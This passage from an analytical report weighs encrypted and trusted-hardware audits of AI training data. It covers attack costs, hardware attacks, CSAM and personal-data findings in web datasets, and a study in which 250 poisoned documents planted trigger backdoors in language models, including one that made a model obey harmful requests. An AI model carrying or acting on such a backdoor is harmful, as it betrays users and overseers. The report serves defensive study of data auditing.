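Hashing records from disk adds about 2.5 milliseconds per record, which is short compared with the time it takes to train a model on one but long compared with the time it takes to count one. An auditor could compute the statistics once and reuse the signed result for every later model trained on the same data.

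*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the auditor also has secrets. The model provider uploads its encrypted model to a protected machine, and the auditor uploads its encrypted test questions to the same machine, since the provider could cheat if it saw them. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed score. The system audits models, but the same approach would let an auditor search a dataset for banned files without revealing the list of those files to the data owner.

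Their prototype ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected machine, $2.61 on a similar unprotected one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using a graphics processor, and newer hardware like Asad and Grunseid's should avoid that expense.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted hardware and undermine Nvidia's, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain outside the scope of its protection, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for the same reason.

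Intel and AMD have both taken limited steps. The researchers had used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations, so Intel updated its list of revoked certificates. Anyone checking attestations against an old copy of the list could still accept the fakes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that also requires physical access to exploit. AMD considered that flaw out of scope too, but released fixes for it in December 2025.

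An operator may also be able to attack through software, though the manufacturers do try to prevent such attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that could let a malicious operator interfere with a protected program, and AMD has released fixes for it. In April 2026, Intel published *TDXRay* in response to researchers who reported that an operator could infer sensitive data by watching how a protected program uses the processor's shared resources. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its security guidelines.

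The attack works when a program's use of memory depends on secret data. A safe audit program would therefore have to use memory the same way whatever the records contain. This partly restores the restriction on branching that makes encrypted computation awkward, but the audit would need far less computation than it would on encrypted data.

Remote attestation also has problems. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could silently divert a connection from a genuine protected machine to a compromised one. A data owner could verify the genuine machine and still send its records to the compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Work on better standards is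 under way.

ANSSI concludes that trusted hardware is a useful extra layer of defence but is not secure enough against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. It adds that cloud companies often insert their own start-up code, which customers can't fully inspect. It advises customers who don't trust their cloud provider to choose another provider or use dedicated machines in a building they control.

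So the developer shouldn't host the machine used for a dataset audit, although it normally runs the server. If the data owner hosts it, the records never leave the owner's premises, but the owner might be able to steal the attestation key and forge a clean verdict. An independent host has less reason to steal the key or forge a verdict, but the other parties have to trust its staff and physical security.

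### Whether trusted hardware makes homomorphic encryption unnecessary

If all the parties trust the hardware's manufacturer and host, homomorphic encryption adds little. Inside trusted hardware, Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 examples in four and a half hours, including attestation. Under homomorphic encryption, Felid takes nearly 11 minutes for 16 texts, with a model of only two layers. An audit program in trusted hardware can also run large classifiers and compare exact values. If the same machine also trains the model, its signed reports link the model to the audited records without the slow cryptographic proofs this would otherwise require.

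The counterargument is that homomorphic encryption protects the data even when a developer has unlimited physical access to its own server, a situation the hardware makers exclude. The developer would find only ciphertexts there. Trusted hardware holds readable records inside the machine, and a later firmware update can't undo the theft of a copy. The data owner also has to trust the manufacturer, its suppliers, and any government that can pressure them. Schnabl and colleagues note that using hardware from several makers would give people more reason to believe the result, but that a single compromised machine would be enough to leak the data.

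The mathematical assumptions behind homomorphic encryption may also fail, as the recent results on lattices show. Goldwasser, whose company sells the technology, calls cryptography "combined with secure hardware" the most powerful tool for protecting digital life.

One option is to use trusted hardware for the audit and homomorphic encryption for the training. An attested program would read the records on the data owner's premises, encrypt them under CKKS, and sign a report listing the verdict and the hashes of the ciphertexts. The developer would then train on those ciphertexts. The report would replace the proof that the ciphertexts contain the audited records. Breaking the hardware would not give the developer readable data, but it could let the owner forge the verdict. The developer would also still have to train under encryption.

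## What encrypted training and encrypted checks cost

Developers can train on encrypted data today only when both the model and the dataset are small. For anything larger, they need readable data or trusted hardware. Checks on encrypted data take less computation than training, but the amount depends on the check. Counting the women in a dataset takes seconds, while searching a million documents with a large language model takes months or years on one cluster.

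### One step of encrypted training

Felid's best-known figure, 650 seconds, is the time for one training step of a two-layer model on a batch of 16 texts. That is about 41 seconds per text on one Nvidia H200, a high-end graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues write that their system "completes fine-tuning" in 650 seconds, but their detailed results show that this time covers only one batch.

A full encrypted training run would take almost six days on one of the test tasks, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The task has about 2,500 training examples, and five passes through them take 780 steps. Without encryption, the same processor should finish in about a minute.

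Felid is still eight times as fast as the system by Rho and colleagues, which takes 5,238 seconds for the same batch. Zhang and colleagues measured both on the same H200, so the gain doesn't come from newer hardware. However, they had to rebuild the older system with a different software library, and its designers might have made it run faster.

Most of the improvement came from faster matrix multiplication. Bootstrapping now takes 407 of the 651 seconds in a step, compared with about a fifth of the time in the older system. Even if everything else took no time, a step would be only 1.6 times as fast, so further progress depends mainly on faster or less frequent bootstrapping. Increasing the batch from 4 texts to 64 cuts the time per text only from 45 seconds to 37, because the number of bootstraps grows with the number of texts.

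If the time grows in proportion to the number of layers, a full-sized BERT would take about four minutes per text. Three passes through 10,000 records would then take about 85 days on one H200.

Simpler networks need less computation. Pirillo and Colombo trained multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention mechanism, on small images and tables of data. Each part of their network learns from its own error signal, so the server uses fewer levels than if it had to carry one error back through every layer. Their system trained up to 8.83 times as fast as earlier encrypted methods, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. Most earlier researchers had trained only logistic regression or the last layer of a finished network under CKKS, or had relied on the client to refresh the ciphertexts.

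Kanpak and colleagues avoid encrypted training because they consider it "impractical at this scale". Their clients fine-tune standard language and image models on unencrypted data, then encrypt and upload only the changes to the final layer. The combined model was right 61 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 48 per cent for a client training alone.

To answer a query using the encrypted final layer, the server multiplies the query by one layer of weights and picks the highest score. This would take a fraction of a second on readable data. Under encryption, it took between 443 and 1,713 seconds on one processor core, or 56 to 255 seconds when a graphics processor restored the levels.

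### Running a finished model

A content classifier only makes predictions, so its weights don't change and can stay unencrypted. This makes running a classifier on encrypted data much easier than training on it, and researchers have studied it far more.

*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists encrypted inference times for BERT-Base, the standard twelve-layer model. One system takes 602 seconds per input. A second takes 344 seconds, but it required replacing some of the model's functions with simpler ones and retraining. A third, which Lim helped build, takes about 101 seconds and keeps the original functions. The paper still calls such systems "far from practical deployment". *A Scalable Multi-GPU Framework for Encrypted Large-Model Inference* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 seconds for the same model, using several graphics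 processors.

Large language models took longer to become feasible. One early system needed 225 seconds to process eight tokens (about six words) with Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Jayashankar and colleagues processed 128 tokens with the same model in 134 seconds on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

In January 2026, Park, Park and colleagues cut this to 85 seconds in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, using the slightly smaller Llama 2 7B and eight much cheaper RTX 4090 cards. Each token of the answer then takes 33 seconds. Their system can handle an input of 4,096 tokens, but only the last 128 are encrypted, and the server processes the rest unencrypted. This suits a dataset audit, where the long instructions about what to look for can be readable and only the record has to stay hidden.

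Large models produce a few very large numbers, which was part of the difficulty. The polynomials that replace functions such as softmax must then be accurate over a wide range, so they need more terms and use up more levels. Park and colleagues rotate the model's vectors to spread a large value over many positions. For example, rotating the vector (0, 10) by 45 degrees gives (7.1, 7.1), which has the same length but a smaller maximum. The reduction can be much greater in a vector with thousands of positions.

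Slides by Park and colleagues give a later result of 15 seconds for 128 encrypted tokens and one second for each further token, on eight RTX 5090 cards. Most of the team works at CryptoLab, which sells homomorphic encryption software.

The fastest figures come from another vendor, the Belgian start-up Belfort. On 30 November 2026 it released Bel-0, a public preview of Llama 3.1 8B that runs entirely on encrypted data. Its chief executive, De Poorter (2026), says in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds on eight B200s and then produces about two tokens a second. He calls this more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. That is true compared with the 33 seconds per token in Park and colleagues' paper, but Bel-0 is only about twice as fast as the system in their slides, which runs on cheaper hardware.

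According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, the Bel-0 preview accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, including any instructions, and handles one request at a time. All users share one secret key, so the preview is suitable only for test data. With separate keys, each user would have to upload about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys once. Bel-0 also provides no proof that the server ran the right model, so an auditor would have to trust the server or check its work another way.

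In a 2026 survey of 20 such systems, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues estimate that running a language model under encryption takes roughly 10,000 times as long as running it on readable text. Prices suggest a similar gap. Belfort estimates that Bel-0 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar if several users shared a processor, while providers sell unencrypted output from models of this size at millions of tokens per dollar.

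Only a fifth of the systems in the survey both run a standard model unchanged and encrypt the whole prompt. An auditor who used a system that alters the model would need to remeasure the classifier's error rates, because replacing its functions could change which records it flags.

### Screening a million documents

Suppose a developer wants to check one million encrypted documents of 128 tokens (about 100 words) each. The classifier can answer with a single token, such as "yes" or "no", so each check takes only as long as generating the first token. At 85 seconds per document, the search would take 2.7 years on one of Park and colleagues' eight-card clusters.

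The table repeats the calculation for other systems. The times aren't directly comparable because the hardware differs so much. The last row uses only Felid's forward pass, the part of a training step that makes predictions.

| Classifier | Encrypted input | Hardware | Seconds per document | One million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Jayashankar and colleagues) | All 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 134 | 4.2 years |
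| Llama 2 7B (Park and colleagues, paper) | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 | 2.7 years |
| Llama (Park and colleagues, slides) | 128 tokens | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 | 174 days |
| Llama 3.1 8B (De Poorter, vendor figure) | Whole prompt, up to 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 5 | 58 days |
| BERT-Base (Jayashankar and colleagues) | Whole input | Several graphics processors | 8 | 93 days |
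| Two-layer BERT (Zhang and colleagues) | Whole input | One H200 | 23 | 269 days |

The search takes about two months with the fastest system. At the survey's ratio of 10,000 to 1, the same cluster would need about eight minutes to search unencrypted documents.

The smaller models in the table are not much faster, mainly because of the software used to run them. Bel-0 runs a model with about 70 times as many weights as BERT-Base in less time, so a BERT classifier that used the newest methods would probably take well under a second. The word-score classifier described earlier would need less than a day, but it suits only crude categories such as spam.

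Screening is also easy to divide up, because each document can be checked independently. With 58 clusters, the search would take one day. The total computing would still be about 11,000 hours on a single B200, which would cost $44,000 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. A company training a medical model might accept this cost, and it could pay less by screening only a sample.

Processing time rises quickly with document length. A text of 1,000 words has roughly 1,300 tokens, so the developer would have to split it into at least eleven pieces for Bel-0, and a million such texts would occupy the cluster for more than a year and a half. The classifier would also miss anything that is harmful only when two pieces are read together. Processing the whole text at once avoids that problem, but the attention computation grows with the square of the text's length.

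However, encrypted computation suits audits better than chatbots. Some systems save time by packing many inputs into the same ciphertexts, but Lim and colleagues note that this works only if the inputs share a key and arrive together. Records in a single owner's dataset meet these conditions, which is rare for inputs from chatbot users. The survey also judges encrypted language models impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for the answer, but this matters less for an audit, which can run overnight. Belfort itself recommends Bel-0 for jobs like classifying documents.

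A developer that has already received ciphertexts for training can't feed them to Bel-0, because Felid's clients upload BERT embeddings and Llama uses its own, which are longer. The data owner would have to encrypt the texts again, and someone would have to check that both uploads contained the same texts.

Counting takes far less computation than classifying. A column of a million ones and zeros fits into 31 ciphertexts. Counting the approved women in the earlier loan example needs no bootstrapping, so it should take seconds on a graphics processor. Computing resources are therefore no obstacle to encrypted statistics about balance and bias, even for datasets much too large to train on under encryption.

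### Faster bootstrapping and special chips

Around 2015, bootstrapping a thousand values took minutes, according to Köstler and Guimarães. Conventional CKKS bootstrapping now refreshes 32,768 values in about nine seconds on one processor core. Using 32 cores only reduces this to 1.09 seconds, because many steps can't run in parallel. Felid's bootstraps average 0.44 seconds each on an H200 GPU.

Köstler and Guimarães's method refreshes 4,096 values in 46 to 83 milliseconds, spread over 192 processor threads. The speed helps most when someone is waiting for a single result. By a rough calculation, the method uses 8 to 14 times as much processor time per value as the conventional method on one core. Training and screening would gain little from it, because they have enough values to refresh to keep every core busy anyway.

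Graphics processors have brought a larger improvement. *EncryptedLLM* reported running GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, more than 200 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. Better software has increased speeds further. In December 2025, Jayashankar and colleagues needed 134 seconds for 128 tokens on eight B200 graphics processors. Less than a year later, Belfort reported five seconds for a nearly identical model, also on eight B200s, which is about 27 times as fast.

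Chips built for encrypted computing could speed it up further. Belfort announced an accelerator in September 2025 (Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025)), but Bel-0 runs on Nvidia's processors. De Poorter now expects that by 2029 dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house. That is a company's target for a product it has not yet delivered, so planning an audit around it would be unwise.

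### What developers can afford

Encrypted training is most likely to be used for fine-tuning on sensitive records. A hospital might have a few thousand short notes and could accept waiting a week for a model. Felid can handle that amount of data, but only with a two-layer model. In the earlier example of a full-sized BERT and 10,000 records, a tenfold speedup would cut training time from 85 days to about nine.

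That seems achievable, because encrypted training is well behind encrypted inference. Felid takes 23 seconds on one processor to run a text through two layers. Park and colleagues' later system takes 15 seconds on eight processors to run one through about 32 layers, each several times as wide. Some of the methods behind this improvement should also work for training.

A complete training step in Felid takes about 1.75 times as long as its forward pass. If that ratio held for Bel-0, training an 8-billion-weight model would take roughly nine seconds per 128-token record, and three passes through 10,000 records would take about three days on eight B200s. This estimate is optimistic because the server would have to store many intermediate ciphertexts for the backward pass, and errors would build up over more layers. Nobody appears to have trained a model of that size this way without the client's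 help.

By the same ratio, a developer who can afford encrypted training can usually afford encrypted screening. Running every record once through a classifier as large as the model being trained would add about a fifth to the cost of three training passes. The exception is a developer training a tiny model, who may need a classifier many times larger than the model to recognise subtle harms.

Pretraining, in which a language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, would take far longer. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. At nine seconds for every 128 tokens, eight B200s would need more than 30,000 years for one pass through them. That estimate is far too low, because it assumes that most weights stay unencrypted, as in LoRA. Pretraining changes every weight, so nearly all the multiplications would involve two ciphertexts.

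A hundredfold speedup would make encrypted fine-tuning of mid-sized models routine, but pretraining would still be impractical. By the same optimistic estimate, a thousandfold speedup would let about 260 B200s pretrain an 8-billion-weight model in a year. The largest models need thousands of times as much computation. For now, companies have to pretrain large models on readable data, so encryption during training gives them no reason to refuse an audit.

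## How much an inspection of readable data finds

Encryption stops an auditor from reading the records, so its effect on an audit depends on how much auditors find when they can read them. In public datasets they have found thousands of abuse images, as well as passports, credit cards and résumés. Usually a program flagged suspicious items and people then checked them. There is much less evidence that inspection works against deliberate poisoning.

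### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web. Each entry includes a caption and a score for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. Developers used parts of the list to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose staff may not legally view such images. He described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

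1. Thiel took the links that LAION had scored as most likely to be explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
2. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are allowed to view the images, checked the matches and rejected mistakes.
3. Thiel searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones, using their embeddings. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
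4. He ran a classifier on images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, and the Canadian Centre checked the ones with the highest scores.
5. He compared exact hashes stored with the dataset against a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of abuse images in the United States.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside reviewers confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The true number was probably higher, because checking the whole dataset at PhotoDNA's limit of about five links a second would have taken 37 years, and about 30 per cent of the links Thiel tried were already dead. His "gut feeling" was that the dataset contained two to five times as many abuse images as he had found.

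The search began with a tip from an AI researcher, Alex Champandard, who had noticed a caption that seemed to describe child exploitation. Nobody could have noticed it if the dataset had been encrypted. PhotoDNA found no matches in the first sample, but the tip led Thiel to look further.

### The cleaned release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. In early 2023, LAION had computed exact hashes of the original images so that users could detect any that a poisoner swapped. LAION (2024) compared these hashes with 16.2 million from the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and another 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links without anyone at LAION opening an image.

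This is the kind of search that encryption allows most easily, but it would have missed much of the material without Thiel's work. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches. At least 1,089 of the removed links, almost half, therefore came only from Thiel's hashes, which he had collected with the help of perceptual matching, similarity searches and human reviewers. (Some of those images were suspected rather than confirmed.)

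LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the dataset's links to abuse images and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. But the bound covers only images on the lists LAION used. Matching exact hashes can't show how many altered copies or previously unknown images remain.

### What human reviewers add

A count of matches can be very misleading. In 2025, Amazon scanned public web data for known abuse images before using the data to train models. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that the scan had flagged 1,098,047 items. Human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 of them, or about one in 251.

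Amazon wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the billions of items it checked, but abuse images were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them 250 to one. An auditor who saw only the decrypted total of flagged items would have thought there were 251 times as many abuse images as there were.

Amazon deliberately set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything. Google and OpenAI also reported suspected abuse images from their training data, but the other companies together filed only "a handful of reports", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Match counts from different companies are therefore hard to compare unless somebody reviews the matches.

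Even readable data may go unexamined for years. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, had been available for download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that image matching and manual review found nearly 680 known or suspected images of child abuse and other harmful material involving minors. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. The Centre did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so the dataset may contain more.

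### Personal documents in CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. They downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries and used software to extract text from the images.

To find résumés, the researchers searched this text for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images they could open. They read these and kept the 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of the 805, they found a LinkedIn profile or other web page that shared at least three details with the résumé. From this they estimated that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 résumés of people with a public online presence. They also found credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates.

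The dataset's creators tried to protect people's privacy with a program that finds and blurs faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the program missed at least 100 million faces. In one group of 139 images with faces, it marked faces in only 119.

The researchers' own software made mistakes too. It flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so they had to check the results by hand. This is one reason they examined millions of entries rather than billions.

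### Which steps could run on encrypted data

Only the computed steps in these audits could move under encryption. The table shows what would remain for people to do.

| Technique | Used by | What a person had to do | On encrypted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash matching | LAION, Thiel | Nothing during the search | Practical, if the data owner also encrypts the hashes |
| Perceptual hash matching | Thiel, Canadian Centre for Child Protection | Reject false matches | Possible but slow; reviewers need decrypted images |
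| Similarity search | Thiel | Confirm the images used as starting points | Possible on encrypted embeddings |
| Abuse classifier | Thiel | Check the highest-scoring images | Possible but slow; reviewers need decrypted images |
| Text extraction and keyword search | Hong and colleagues | Read the flagged documents | Possible in principle, with far more computation |
| Comparing résumés with online profiles | Hong and colleagues | Do the whole comparison | Not possible without decryption |

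These audits all examined material from the public web, but the most likely uses of encrypted training involve private records. A hospital's notes are unlikely to contain many abuse images and are already known to contain personal information. For these records, wrong labels and deliberate poisoning are probably bigger concerns.

### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

A poisoner wants to avoid detection and may need to plant very few records. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many an attack needs. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

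Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. An attack succeeded if the finished model did this but otherwise wrote normally.

The attack worked with 250 documents on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

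If the documents in that dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, an auditor would have to open about three million at random for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used to fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning is closer to what developers can do under encryption. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little whether the dataset contained 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. A hospital therefore can't rely on adding clean records to prevent such an attack.

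The experiments covered only simple backdoors. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. A program should be able to spot the gibberish easily, so the main experiment is better evidence of how few documents an attacker needs than of how well an attacker can hide them.

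Other work suggests that poisoning can be very hard to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that their poisoning survived all eleven data-level defences they tested.

### Whether reading the data matters less than it seems

Audits of web data found large numbers of illegal images and personal documents that nobody had tried to disguise. A developer that trains on data it can't read loses the chance to find such material by inspection. It may lose little protection against a skilled attacker who hides poison well, because random samples miss rare poison and filters can fail even when they cover the whole dataset.

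It also considers only inspection before training, but readable data is also useful after something goes wrong, because investigators then know what to look for. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, while the defender can examine the dataset and the trained model afterwards. If users discovered that a certain phrase made a model misbehave, a developer with readable data could search for documents containing it, check what else their supplier had sent, and retrain without those documents. With ciphertexts, the developer would need the key holder's help to learn the result of each search.

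However, finding a bad record doesn't always reveal where it came from. Amazon's training images were readable, but according to The Star, it gave NCMEC almost no information about their origin, so investigators could do nothing with its reports. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC said the reports lacked even the image file or its hash. Amazon later supplied web addresses for the confirmed images where it had them.

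Tracing therefore depends on records of where each item came from, which a developer can keep without reading the items. The developer could log who sent each ciphertext and require the data owner to keep a list of original sources. The log would identify the data owner but not necessarily whoever planted a bad record in the owner's files.

Removing bad links has limits even when the whole dataset is readable. Deleting only the bad links from LAION-5B would have let anyone find them by comparing the old and new versions, so LAION also deleted about 65 million other entries. But removing links doesn't change models that developers have already trained, and Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models. He estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

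The strongest argument for keeping data readable is that it allows later investigation. The data owner can make this possible by keeping the original records, provided that it cooperates and investigators can confirm that these are the records used in training.

### Testing the trained model

Auditors can also test the finished model for traces of its training data, because models sometimes memorise parts of it. Hong and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers extracted personal information from ChatGPT and got image generators to produce near-copies of training images. If a model reproduces a patient's unpublished record, the record was almost certainly in the data. If it doesn't, the auditor learns little, because models don't memorise everything and the right prompt may be hard to find.

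A model's harmful behaviour is weaker evidence about its training data. An image generator can produce abuse images by combining what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children, according to a passage from Thiel's study quoted by 404 Media. A developer would still want to fix such a model, but its outputs alone wouldn't prove that anyone had supplied illegal images.

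Ordinary tests can also miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger. Specialised tests do somewhat better. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the trained model sometimes detected their poisoning, though less reliably when it needed a trigger to activate it. They recommend such audits in addition to checks on the data.

When the weights are encrypted, the key holder has to decrypt the answer to every test question. Testing is also slow, and at Felid's speed, 10,000 questions would take one processor about 64 hours. Felid's models return labels rather than text, so an auditor couldn't get them to output a memorised record.

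Testing is much faster if the key holder decrypts the model and either tests it or gives it to an independent tester. The tester could use ordinary software, inspect the weights directly, and try millions of possible triggers. But anyone who receives the decrypted model may be able to extract memorised records from it. A hospital that encrypted its data to keep patient records from the developer might therefore prefer an outside tester, or a test in trusted hardware that releases only the results.
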